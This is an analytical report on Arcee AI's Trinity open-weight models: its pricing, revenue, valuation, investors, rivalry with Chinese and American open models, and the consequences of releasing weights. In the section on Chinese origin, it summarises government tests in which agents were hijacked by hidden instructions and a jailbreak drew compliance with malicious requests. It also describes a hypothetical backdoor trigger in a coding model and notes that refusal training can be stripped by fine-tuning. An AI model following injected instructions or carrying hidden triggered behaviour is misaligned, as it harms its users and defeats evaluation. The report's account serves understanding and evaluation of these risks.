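Competition did less damage than the theory predicts because there was little business to compete for. In May, OpenRouter counted 3.8 billion tokens a week for Trinity-Large-Thinking. Even if all of them had been output tokens, at $0.85 per million, customers would have paid about $3,200 a week, or less than $170,000 a year, and some of that may have gone to Parasail. The earlier Trinity-Large-Preview had averaged about 100 times as many tokens a week on the same platform, but a pricing page lists its input and output as free. The counts come from different months and the models are not identical, though the paid one was better.

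By October OpenRouter listed only one host for the model, at Arcee's price. By early November it listed no host or price. As of 19 November, Arcee AI's *Pricing* didn't list Trinity either. A large customer could still have a private arrangement, and anyone can still download the weights. Arcee AI's *Deprecation Policy* says the company may retire hosted versions while the downloads stay available.

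Arcee now sells access to other developers' models instead. Its list has two GLM models from Z.ai, two Kimi models from Moonshot and two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all of them Chinese. Opper, which resells access to Arcee's service, says on its page *Arcee* that the arrangement is meant to last only until the next generation of Trinity is ready.

The prices help to explain why Trinity went. These are per million tokens:

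| Model | Host | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity-Large-Thinking, until autumn | Arcee | $0.25 | $0.80 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Arcee | $0.15 | $0.50 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | LLMBase | $0.20 | $0.60 |
| Kimi K3 | Arcee | $3.00 | $15.00 |
| Kimi K3 | LLMBase | $4.00 | $18.00 |

Arcee sells GLM-5.3-Flash, the current version of the model McQuade says he is chasing, for almost 40% less than it charged for Trinity. A customer who only wanted a cheap, capable model had no reason to choose Trinity over GLM-5.3-Flash. Arcee also undercuts the prices that LLMBase, a European host, lists on its *Trinity Large Thinking* page by 17% to 25%. Arcee is itself acting as a rival host here, selling models that Z.ai and Moonshot paid to train.

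This business could keep developers' accounts open until a new Trinity model arrives. It is unlikely to justify a billion-dollar valuation, because any company with servers can offer the same service.

### Adapting models for particular customers

Arcee earned its first revenue by post-training models for large companies, and Bort reported in January 2026 that it still sold this service. The only revenue figure it seems to have published comes from that earlier business. In a July 2024 interview that Arcee republished, McQuade said the company had $2 million in revenue and a good chance of becoming profitable by early 2025. Customers signed annual contracts for a software licence, paid extra to run their models, and could also buy support and managed services.

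Emergence Capital, an Arcee investor, describes two unnamed customers from that period on its page *Arcee AI*. A financial services firm raised its benchmark scores by 23% and cut its costs by 96%, and an insurer improved performance by 83% and cut costs by 89%. Emergence does not say what the firms had used before or how large the contracts were, and even a 96% saving would not support much of a fee if the original bill was small.

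Arcee has an advantage over a host in adapting its models for customers. Both have the finished weights, but Arcee also has the training software, the unpublished data mixture and people who remember what went wrong in training. Atkins said that controlling the whole process lets Arcee start a customer's changes earlier in training, according to TBPN Digest's *Arcee AI launches 400B-parameter sovereign US language model* (2026). A hospital group, for instance, might want medical records included in pretraining, before the model is trained to chat. Arcee gave away part of this advantage when it published TrueBase, the snapshot from partway through Trinity Large's pretraining, because a capable competitor can start from there too.

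The larger difficulty is finding enough skilled people to do the work. Arcee had 14 researchers in June 2026, according to AI Engineer. To earn $46 million a year from customer projects alone, it would need each researcher to bring in $3.3 million, which would leave nobody to train the next model. Arcee already ran into this limit in 2025, when it turned customers away to build Trinity.

### Software, support and government work

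Arcee aims to earn money by selling tools that let customers adapt the models themselves. In an interview that TBPN Digest summarised, Atkins described a plan to provide the software, instruction and hardware, and to reserve consulting for cases that warrant it. The platform for continued training that Arcee pitched to investors before the Series B is part of the same approach.

Arcee has not published a design, but such a platform would probably repeat a cycle like this one, here for an insurer that uses a model to sort claims:

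1. The model sorts a week's claims, and the software records each decision along with any correction an employee makes.
2. The software turns the corrections into training examples and holds some back as a test.
3. A training run adjusts a copy of the weights.
4. The insurer compares the copy with the current model on the held-back claims and on older ones, to make sure that it has not forgotten anything.
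5. If the copy does better, it replaces the current model.

After a year the insurer would have a model that fits its business and a record of how that model was developed. It could legally take the weights elsewhere, but it would have to rebuild the development process. That gives Arcee a reason to expect renewals, which selling tokens does not. Atkins also argued that large models bring in business because a trillion-parameter model is too expensive for most people to run at home, so they need a company to run it for them. This is true, but it helps every host of large open models equally.

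But the continued-training platform does not have to run on Trinity. Competitors can offer the same cycle with GLM or Kimi, and customers who don't object to a Chinese model would usually start from whichever model is strongest. Arcee also gives away some of its tools. It released MergeKit first, and then nac, the program it uses internally to run agents on long tasks, on the day it expanded its API. Arcee has announced no customers for the platform.

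Support contracts are easier to defend from rivals. Trinity comes without a warranty, and a bank that builds on it may want a company to answer questions, fix faults and promise that the model will still be maintained in three years. A rival host can answer questions, but only Arcee can plausibly promise a successor model. Arcee was selling support in 2024, but it has never said how much of its revenue came from those contracts.

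Neither Arcee nor the Energy Department has announced any payment for GS1, so the government work looks promising mainly as a reference Arcee can show other customers.

Arcee may also earn money from a partnership with Hugging Face, which in 2026 became the exclusive home for Arcee's models, datasets and "agent traces", the records of what agents did on a task. AI Engineer calls it a multi-million-dollar partnership, but it is not clear which company pays the other. If Hugging Face is paying, the deal alone could bring in more than Arcee's total revenue in 2024. Arcee may instead be paying Hugging Face, perhaps for storage and distribution.

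### How much revenue the valuation needs

Arcee has not published a revenue figure since its July 2024 figure of $2 million. The estimated post-money valuation of $1.15 billion is 575 times that, but the multiple isn't very informative because the revenue figure is over two years old and the business has changed. It is more useful to ask how much revenue would make the valuation ordinary.

Investors often compare startups by dividing their valuation by annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of current subscriptions and contracts. Glean, which sells AI search to businesses, was last valued at $7.2 billion and reached $200 million of ARR in December 2025, as Garfinkle (2025) reported in *Glean hits $200 million ARR, up from $100 million nine months back*. Its valuation was therefore 36 times its ARR. Applied Intuition, which makes software for autonomous vehicles, raised money at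 a $15 billion valuation in June 2025. In *Applied Intuition at $830M/year up 2x YoY*, Asplund (2026) puts this at 18 times "forward" revenue, meaning the estimated $830 million for the year then in progress. The valuation was 36 times the previous year's revenue of $415 million. These multiples reflect fast growth, since both companies were doubling their revenue in a year or less.

The table shows the revenue Arcee would need at those multiples and at two round-number ones. The last two columns show how many output tokens it would have to sell if those sales were its only revenue.

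| Valuation divided by revenue | Annual revenue | Output tokens at $0.90 per million | Output tokens at $0.80 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | $32 million | 35 trillion | 40 trillion |
| 25 | $46 million | 51 trillion | 58 trillion |
| 18 | $64 million | 71 trillion | 80 trillion |
| 10 | $115 million | 128 trillion | 144 trillion |

At the rate OpenRouter recorded in May, Trinity-Large-Thinking would process about 0.2 trillion tokens a year, including input. Fifty-one trillion tokens is about 260 times that amount.

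Output tokens are also a generous way to count, because agents read far more than they write. Take the 50-step task from the earlier example, and assume that the model writes half of the 2,000 tokens added at each step. Most of the input at each step is text that the host has already processed. Hosts store the intermediate results for such text and charge less for it, in Trinity's case $0.06 per million tokens. At Arcee's last prices the whole task costs:

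- 108,000 tokens of new input at $0.25 per million: $0.03
- 2.84 million tokens of stored input at $0.06 per million: $0.17
- 50,000 tokens of output at $0.80 per million: $0.04

A task that uses 3 million tokens costs about $0.24. To earn $46 million a year, Arcee would have to sell more than 500,000 such tasks a day. Trinity-Large-Preview's peak traffic, when the model was free, was equal to about 19,000 such tasks a day. If all those users had stayed and paid, Arcee would have earned about $1.7 million a year.

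Contracts are a more realistic source of revenue. Forty-six customers paying $1 million a year each would bring in $46 million annually, as would 230 paying $200,000. A company with 30 employees could serve the 46 customers if most of the work were automated.

Even $46 million would only make the price look normal today, and venture investors buy shares to sell them later for much more. If the Series B investors want a 30% annual return over five years, Arcee has to be worth about $4.3 billion by then. At 10 times revenue, a reasonable assumption for a company that no longer doubles its sales every year, it would need annual sales of $430 million. Issuing more shares along the way would raise both figures.

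### Two companies with published sales

Prime Intellect, which supplied the computing clusters for Trinity, is a useful comparison because it also trains open models. It raised $130 million in a Series A and reported annualised revenue of more than $100 million, which it had reached in under a year. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by 12, so it measures the current rate of sales, not money already earned. If Arcee had that much revenue, its estimated $1.15 billion valuation would be less than 12 times its annualised revenue.

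Prime Intellect sells computing power, along with software for reinforcement learning, testing and running agents. Customers can use these with anyone's models, so the company doesn't depend on its own models being the best, and it earns money when other developers train theirs. It lists Arcee as a customer, so part of Arcee's spending on training becomes Prime Intellect's revenue.

But a dollar of that revenue is probably worth less than a dollar of software sales, because a company that rents out chips usually has to pay for them first. If Prime Intellect passed 80 cents (an invented figure) of each dollar on to data centres, its $100 million would leave $20 million for everything else. A software company with $25 million in sales and few running costs could have as much left.

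Articul8 AI is closer to what Arcee says it wants to become. It sells specialised models as part of a platform that factories, power companies and similar customers can run on their own premises. In June 2026 it had a pre-money valuation of $500 million, half of Arcee's, and more than $100 million in "cumulative total contract value". That total covers every contract it has signed, including payments due in future years, so it is much larger than annual revenue. If the average contract lasts three years, the contracts are worth around $33 million a year and the valuation is 15 times that. Articul8 also expected to add at least $10 million a year from a single deal in which an industrial software company builds the platform into its own products.

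Arcee has reported nothing comparable, yet investors valued it at twice as much. Perhaps it has large undisclosed contracts. More likely, investors paid for the chance that a company able to pretrain its own models will become far more valuable than one that mostly adapts existing models.

### Why many investors refused

The Wall Street Journal article in Mint gives two reasons why venture investors were reluctant to fund open-weight companies. They doubted that a company could earn real revenue from a model that anyone may use for free, and they feared that such models would erode the businesses of OpenAI and Anthropic, in which many of them own shares. Of the $255.5 billion that AI startups raised in the first quarter of 2026, nearly two thirds went to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

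The second reason comes largely from Joe Floyd, a general partner at Emergence Capital, which co-led the Series B. He recalled investors saying repeatedly that backing Arcee "will hurt my investment in Anthropic or OpenAI". Floyd was an early investor in Arcee and helped it raise money, so he had good reason to prefer this explanation to the simpler one, that the investors thought Arcee would fail. Investors also like to give founders an inoffensive reason for refusing.

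The excuse is rather weak financially. Turning down Arcee would hardly protect a fund's Anthropic shares from open models, since Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek publish stronger ones anyway. If open models reduced the value of a $1 billion holding by a fifth, the fund would lose $200 million, and a stake in Arcee might even offset some of that loss. A fund could more sensibly worry that backing a competitor might mean a smaller allocation in Anthropic's or OpenAI's next round.

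Open-weight companies can threaten closed developers' profits even if they make no money themselves, because a free model can force down the price of a closed one without earning its developer anything. OpenAI has recently cut prices on some of its best models. If Arcee's models only lowered competitors' prices, customers would get the savings and Arcee's shareholders would be left with the cost of training.

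McQuade said he had met skepticism from probably every fund that now praises American open models on X. He responds mostly that the market is becoming more receptive. Michael Stewart of M12, another Arcee investor, told the Journal that an open model could become people's default. Companies whose AI bills have multiplied have good reason to look for cheaper models, and many have switched to Chinese ones.

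Public investors have also backed developers that publish their weights. Z.ai raised $558 million and MiniMax raised $620 million when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to Forbes Croatia. This is good evidence that a company can give away its weights and still raise money. It is weaker evidence for Arcee, whose model had few paying users while demand for open models was growing quickly.

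### What Vista and the corporate investors may gain

Vista could solve part of the sales problem. Arcee will work "extensively" with the companies Vista owns, according to Garfinkle. Many of these companies are adding AI to their products and need a supplier. Vista can introduce Arcee to all of them, whereas a rival host would have to approach them one at a time. Neither Arcee nor Vista has said how many will buy anything, or whether any has signed.

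Vista might earn more from its software companies using Arcee than from owning Arcee's shares. Suppose one of those companies spends $10 million a year on closed models, and Arcee adapts a model that can do half of that work at a fifth of the price. The company saves $4 million a year. If a buyer would pay 15 times profit for the company, the saving adds $60 million to its value. The company could download GLM or Trinity even if Vista invested nothing, so the gain has to come from Arcee's engineers making the model good enough to use.

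These sales would be real revenue, but poor evidence of demand from independent customers. If Vista owned 5% of Arcee and investors valued Arcee at 25 times revenue, a $1 million-a-year contract with a Vista company would raise Arcee's valuation by $25 million and the value of Vista's stake by $1.25 million, more than the first year's fee. Vista would therefore have a reason to encourage contracts that an independent customer might refuse. Anyone valuing Arcee later would want to know how much of its revenue comes from companies its shareholders control, and whether those companies renew their contracts.

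The corporate investors have their own business reasons to back Arcee. When Arcee raised its strategic round in July 2025, McQuade said it would sell to businesses and governments through the networks of M12 (Microsoft's venture fund), Wipro, Hitachi, Samsung and Aramco. Wipro installs software for large companies and could charge for fitting Arcee's models into their systems. Microsoft could rent servers to customers who run open models. Hitachi's venture fund was interested in small models that work in factories without specialised AI chips.

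Arcee has since moved away from what Hitachi's fund praised. In 2025 it said its next big model would have 120 to 140 billion parameters, but it built one with 400 billion and now wants to build one with a trillion. Nano and Mini would still suit a factory, but Arcee has not updated either since December 2025. It also reported no sales through its investors' networks in the 14 months between the two rounds. Hitachi, M12, Wipro and Aramco's P7 invested again anyway, and they may know of undisclosed contracts.

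## The case for American open-weight models

Arcee's pitch depends on a shortage: companies want open-weight models, and few of the good ones are American. The argument has four premises:

1. Many organisations need models they can hold and run themselves.
2. The best of those models are Chinese.
3. Chinese origin is a real cost to some buyers.
4. Other American suppliers leave room for Arcee.

The case for Arcee depends on four claims: some companies have to run their own models, they care where those models come from, the best open models are Chinese, and Arcee's American rivals leave it enough room. A company that doesn't have to run its own model can buy from OpenAI or Anthropic. A company that does, but doesn't care where the model comes from, can download GLM or Kimi. A company that does care can still choose a model from Nvidia. There is strong evidence that the best open models are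 Chinese, but much weaker evidence that American rivals leave Arcee much room.

### Who needs to run their own model

When Arcee raised its strategic round in 2025, McQuade said the buyers he had in mind included regulated companies in healthcare, finance and telecoms, the public sector, and energy and industrial firms with "air-gapped" machines, which have no connection to the internet. An air-gapped factory cannot use a model that runs only on OpenAI's servers, but a closed model in a cloud company's secure data centre may satisfy a hospital's privacy rules.

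Other companies want control over their models even though they don't strictly need it. Airbnb told congressional investigators that closed models gave it "limited flexibility" and open ones "full flexibility", according to Uren's Lawfare column *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026). Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which it could not have done without the weights. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists privacy, security and the ability to audit and modify a model as reasons for choosing open models, but attributes a significant share of their growth to cost.

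Demand for open models is large. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter and found that open-weight models handled about a third of it by late 2025. Uren reports that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models by August 2026. Nearly a third of AI requests at Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, went to open models in June, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

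But the developers in the OpenRouter figures were renting the models from a host, so the figures don't measure how many organisations need to run one themselves. They omit companies that do, and OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than a typical bank to switch to whatever is cheapest. Half of the Fortune 500 reportedly deploy private or open models through Hugging Face. That is a closer measure of this need, although it counts a company with one small experiment the same as one that runs its call centre on an open model.

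Some organisations need their own models, but nobody has a good count of how many organisations do. Many others use open models because they are cheap, and may switch to closed models if those become cheap enough.

### How far ahead the Chinese models are

Chinese developers lead the current rankings of open-weight models by a wide margin. The best open models are two to five months behind closed ones, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's autumn 2026 report. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test that ran every model in the same agent program, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of tasks, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leading model.

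The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured a larger gap. It judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI used different tests and evaluated the model in April, before GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 came out.

Open models are much weaker at science. On Terminal-Bench-Science, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and most other open models scored below 10%, compared with 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Arcee wants Genesis-Science-1 to do this kind of work. The low scores mean that Arcee would have a smaller Chinese lead to overcome in science than in coding, but they also suggest that the work is hard.

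Chinese models' share of use depends heavily on the measure and the date. Aubakirova and colleagues found that Chinese open models rose from as little as 1.2% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Their average over the year was 13.0%, slightly less than the 13.7% for open models from everywhere else, though people usually repeat the 30% figure. The study covers only OpenRouter, and its authors work for that company and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz.

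The Chinese share has since grown much larger. In the latest week tracked as of 3 December 2026, Chinese developers' models processed 73% of OpenRouter's tokens and American ones 19%, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026). But consumers mostly used American models, which had more than 90% of the traffic to American and Chinese AI websites in August 2025, according to an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cited in the same article.

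In January 2026, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told Forbes that about 20% of AI startups used open models and that roughly 80% of those startups used Chinese ones, according to Forbes Croatia. By that estimate, about 16% of all AI startups used Chinese open models. The figures were one investor's impression, not survey results.

Chinese developers also lead in downloads. Stanford researchers found that they had 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share over the past year at 41%. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the same platform, found that China took the lead in cumulative downloads in August 2025 and was more than 400 million ahead by March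 2026.

These figures are weak evidence about the market for a model as big as Trinity Large. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those with more than 100 billion for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an account of Hugging Face's summer report. Arcee earned its first revenue by adapting models, so a more relevant figure is that 63% of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025 started from a Chinese base model.

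Chinese models are cheaper than American ones, but the gap per task is smaller than token prices suggest. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, according to the congressional investigators Uren cites, but a model that writes more tokens to do the same job loses some of its price advantage. Claude Fable 5's list price per output token is 11 times that of the older GLM-5.2. On DeepSWE, Fable 5 cost an average of $13.41 per task, 3.4 times GLM-5.3's average of $3.99.

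### What Chinese origin costs a buyer

People who warn against Chinese models often combine five worries. Each has a different remedy:

| Worry | Does running the model locally help? | Does further training help? |
|---|---|---|
| Data goes to China | Yes | Unnecessary |
| Slanted or censored answers | No | Yes, though not completely |
| Security flaws or hidden behaviour | Only partly | Uncertain |
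| Procurement bans | No | Probably not |
| Loss of future versions | Only for versions already downloaded | No |

A company that uses a Chinese developer's own service has good reason to worry about its data. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, a cybersecurity researcher told Reuters in November 2026 that unidentified parties had accessed confidential data sent to MiniMax, even when users had asked the company not to keep it. But a bank that runs MiniMax's model on its own servers doesn't have to send MiniMax anything, and it can block the servers' internet access to be sure. If it can't afford the servers, it can use an American company that hosts the model.

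Running a model locally does not change its answers. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025 and found that they repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. It later asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions and found that the answers agreed with an average of about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. An American insurer that sorts claims in English would rarely notice these talking points, but a newspaper or a school might.

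Further training can remove much of the slant. Nous Research, an American developer, retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on about 29,000 answers written by Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines. The training data came to about 53 million tokens, less than 0.3% of what Arcee used to teach its January chat model to follow instructions. Nous then asked the original and retrained models 803 questions on subjects such as democracy and freedom of expression. Another model, Grok 4.7, graded the answers and had to quote any phrase it judged to be propaganda. The share of answers with propaganda fell from 22% to 0.9%, according to Razzaq (2026), in *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B*. The retrained model did about as well as the original on other tasks.

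Retraining did less to restore the facts Qwen had left out. The average score for stating the required facts rose only from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5, and 216 of the 803 answers still scored zero. Nous also designed the test. Even so, a small developer removed most of the overt propaganda cheaply, which weakens the case for paying much more for an American model on these grounds alone.

Security is harder to fix. CAISI tested how easily an attacker could hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common "jailbreak", wording meant to get around a model's safety training, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94%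 of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Running the model locally would not prevent a hijacking, because the attacker only needs the agent to read a document containing the hidden instructions.

These results don't show that DeepSeek planted the weaknesses, and they may not apply to newer models. CAISI did not include Trinity in the comparison, so the results are not evidence that Arcee's models are safer. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that government tests of Chinese models have been "slow and sporadic". The official saw CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3, which UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published in July, was much faster. It measured how well the model could attack other people's computers, which matters more to potential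 victims than to a company deciding whether to use the model.

A developer could also hide a behaviour on purpose. It might train a coding model to write secure code unless a request contains a certain phrase, in which case the model leaves a hole that an attacker could use. Ordinary tests would miss this unless they happened to include the phrase, and further training without the phrase might leave the behaviour in place. In a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned of behaviour that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Uren calls the report "a bit handwavy" about this risk and points out that the risk applies to any AI system. Customers can't find hidden behaviour by reading Trinity's 400 billion parameters either. The practical difference is that customers could sue an American company and the Chinese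 government has less power over it.

DoorDash, one of the companies the committees studied, treats everything a model produces as untrusted. It also checks each model file against its digital fingerprint. This check would show whether someone had altered the file after release, but not what the developer had trained the model to do.

A procurement ban is a buyer's best reason to reject a Chinese model, because no technical fix gets around it. In October 2026 the government made public an order banning DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. The two committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models in federal systems and in work on federal contracts, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they also want to remove Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical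 infrastructure and bar the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. If Congress or the administration adopted these recommendations, a software contractor might need an American model even if a Chinese one was better and cheaper.

Some companies are preparing for that. Cursor told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Cursor is an unlikely customer for Arcee, though, because SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, bought it in August. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support and DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families, so neither seems to consider Chinese origin a decisive problem.

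Buyers also have to consider future versions. The House committees reported that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that lost access to new versions could keep running the one it had downloaded, but it would fall further behind with each release. The committees compare this to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. A model is usually easier to replace than that equipment, but a company that had adapted a model to its business would have to repeat the work. Choosing an American model doesn't remove the risk entirely, since Meta's apparent retreat from Llama left American users in a similar position.

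A model's Chinese origin is a serious drawback for federal agencies and their contractors, and perhaps for operators of power grids or hospitals. For most other businesses, it seems to be a modest drawback that they can reduce themselves. American use of Chinese models has grown rapidly, which suggests that many of these businesses agree.

### The American competition

Arcee had few American rivals when it began pitching investors in January 2026. The best American open model was then OpenAI's gpt-oss, which OpenAI had deliberately kept small and efficient, as Forbes Croatia noted. By December the field was crowded, mostly with companies that have far more money:

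| Supplier | Open models | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Nemotron | Chip sales |
| Reflection | Beam | More than $2 billion from investors, including Nvidia |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling | Investors, including Nvidia |
| Poolside | Laguna | Investors, including Nvidia |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | Closed models and investors |
| Meta | Muse-Glimmer | Advertising |
| Amazon | A first open-weight model, in late 2026 | Cloud computing and retail |
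| Arcee | Trinity | About $200 million from investors, including the reported Series B |

Nvidia is both a competitor and a financier. It builds its own models, has started a coalition of labs to contribute to open ones, and has made big investments in Reflection, Poolside and Thinking Machines, according to Mint. It can give models away indefinitely because people who run them need chips. Hugging Face sees many of these releases as demonstrations of Nvidia's hardware, 华尔街见闻 reports. Amazon could likewise earn money by renting out servers. Arcee has no comparable business to support its models.

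Nvidia is also winning the kind of customer Arcee wants. The payments company Ramp and the accounting firm EY are adapting Nvidia's models to financial documents, according to PYMNTS.

Reflection is the rival most like Arcee. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, two former DeepMind researchers, founded it in 2024, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*. It announced Beam on 5 October 2026 and has held talks to raise $2.5 billion at a valuation of $25 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026). That valuation would be about 22 times Arcee's estimated post-money valuation.

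Reflection released Beam's weights on 16 October with much of what a company needs to adapt the model. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) describes code templates for further training and tools that measure how a customer's changes affect the model's abilities and safety guardrails. Reflection also published compressed versions of the model and ready-made settings for several popular programs that run models. Arcee hopes to earn money from a platform for the same kind of work, so it will have to offer something better than Reflection's free tools.

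Beam launched with more than 40 partners, including Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft. Microsoft's venture fund, M12, owns part of Arcee, but the stake evidently does not commit Microsoft to Arcee's models.

Even the gap that McQuade says drew him into pretraining has narrowed. Meta released Muse-Glimmer-30B this autumn under an Apache licence, and people have downloaded it 1.25 million times, according to 凤凰网. Its 30 billion parameters make it a closer competitor to Trinity Mini than to Trinity Large. Thinking Machines' Inkling-2-Mini collected 6,921 likes on Hugging Face in 13 days, the fastest rise of any Western model there. Arcee needs that kind of attention too, although likes don't measure use.

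Arcee may still have room in this market, which is growing fast. Paid tokens on OpenRouter rose 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026. Spending rose only 7.6-fold because the average price fell by 83%, but a supplier that kept its share would still have multiplied its revenue. Large buyers often want a second supplier, and some may not want to depend on Nvidia for both chips and models. A small company can also give a customer more of its researchers' time than Meta or Amazon would.

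The House committees' main proposal is a national programme that would give American open-weight developers public computing power, shared testing facilities, federal agencies as early customers, and lawful access to leading American models for training. It could help Arcee more than its richer rivals. Reflection could apply for the same help, but free computing is worth more to a company with $150 million than to one with billions. Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby hard against the provision on access to leading models.

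None of this gives buyers who have ruled out Chinese models a reason to choose Trinity today. Several American alternatives are stronger, and their developers can afford to keep improving them. Arcee's chance of winning these buyers depends on its next model or on the service it sells with its models.

### How American is Arcee?

A model can be called American because of the company that publishes it, the place where it was trained, the model it started from, or the people who own the company. Arcee does well on the first three criteria. It is a San Francisco company, says it trained Trinity in the United States, and pretrained the model from scratch.

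Most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters that appeared in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's account of the Hugging Face report. The account lists Trinity Large among the few pretrained from scratch, along with Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron 3. A ban on "Chinese-developed" models would have to specify whether it covers an American company's retrained version of Qwen. Arcee's customers would not face that uncertainty, because Trinity Large is not derived from a Chinese model.

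Trinity uses methods from DeepSeek and Alibaba, including DeepSeek's basic expert design. This shouldn't worry a buyer, because a published method doesn't carry its inventor's political views or hidden instructions into a model, though training data can. Other language models generated more than 8 trillion tokens of the text prepared for Trinity, and a customer concerned about slant should ask which ones. American origin doesn't guarantee neutrality either. Nous rejected Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra as a teacher because of its uneven record on Chinese topics.

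Arcee's ownership is more international. Prosperity7 belongs to the Saudi state oil company Aramco, Hitachi is Japanese, and Wipro is Indian. The three probably own only a small part of the company. On the earlier estimates, investors in the strategic round together bought about 8% of Arcee, which the Series B diluted to about 7%. Even if the three had also bought half of the Series B, their combined stake would be less than 14%. A board seat or a veto over major decisions could give them more influence than their stake alone would.

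These shareholders hardly matter to a bank that downloads Trinity, because they can't see the bank's data or change the weights on its servers, and none of them is Chinese. The Energy Department evidently did not object to them, since it announced its partnership with Arcee a year after Prosperity7 invested. Military and intelligence customers may be stricter, because the US government reviews a contractor's foreign ownership before clearing it for classified work. Mistral is the obvious choice for a French ministry that wants to avoid depending on a foreign power, since Arcee is foreign whoever owns it. Aramco's investment may help Arcee sell in Saudi Arabia.

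Arcee's current service is a bigger problem for buyers who want an American supplier. Every model on its November price list was Chinese, including GLM from Z.ai, a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List of companies subject to export restrictions. A federal contractor that had to avoid Chinese models could use Trinity only by downloading the weights and running the model itself, or by making a private arrangement with a host.

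## Safety and legal duties when model weights are released

Arcee cannot take back a copy of Trinity once it has been downloaded, whether by a contractor or by someone Arcee would refuse to serve as a customer.

Arcee has much more control over its hosted service than over downloaded weights. Arcee AI's *Terms of Service* forbid customers from spreading computer viruses, impersonating people or automating high-risk decisions in fields such as health, credit and critical infrastructure. Arcee can cut off a customer at any time, with or without a reason. Those rules don't apply to someone who runs the downloaded weights. Arcee AI said Trinity's licence has "no field-of-use restrictions", and a model on a private server doesn't have to send Arcee any record of its use. Criminal law still applies to the user, but Arcee would probably never learn of a crime committed with the model.

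Other companies that host Trinity can set rules only for their own customers. DigitalOcean (2026) barred users of its Trinity preview from supporting any military purpose. An army could get around the ban by downloading the model, and the licence would allow it.

Releasing weights also makes mistakes harder to correct. If OpenAI finds that a closed model helps attackers, it can retrain the model, add a filter or withdraw it for all its users at once. Arcee could publish a safer Trinity, but people with old copies could ignore it. Deleting the model from Hugging Face would not delete those copies, and anyone may repost them. The page for *Trinity-Large-Base*, for example, also appears under an account that isn't Arcee's.

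Developers usually train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and hosts often add a separate filter that checks requests and responses. People who run the weights themselves can leave out the filter and can weaken or remove the refusals with further training, which takes far less computation than building the model did. Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds and leaves much of its underlying knowledge in place.

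The developer's lack of control over released weights also benefits honest users. When Arcee stopped listing Trinity on its hosted service in autumn 2026, customers who had downloaded the weights could keep using the model. Arcee AI and the Energy Department noted in their joint announcement of Genesis-Science-1 (GS1) that laboratories may need to preserve one version of a model for years. A scientist can then repeat an old calculation with the same model, though its faults also remain.

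Running a model privately also protects data. Arcee's terms let it use customers' inputs and outputs to improve its models, except for confidential personal information. A company that runs its own copy of Trinity doesn't have to grant that permission. Outside researchers can study the weights directly, while users of a closed model usually see only its answers. And customers who download a model depend less on the prices and policies of a few large suppliers.

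### What Arcee publishes about safety

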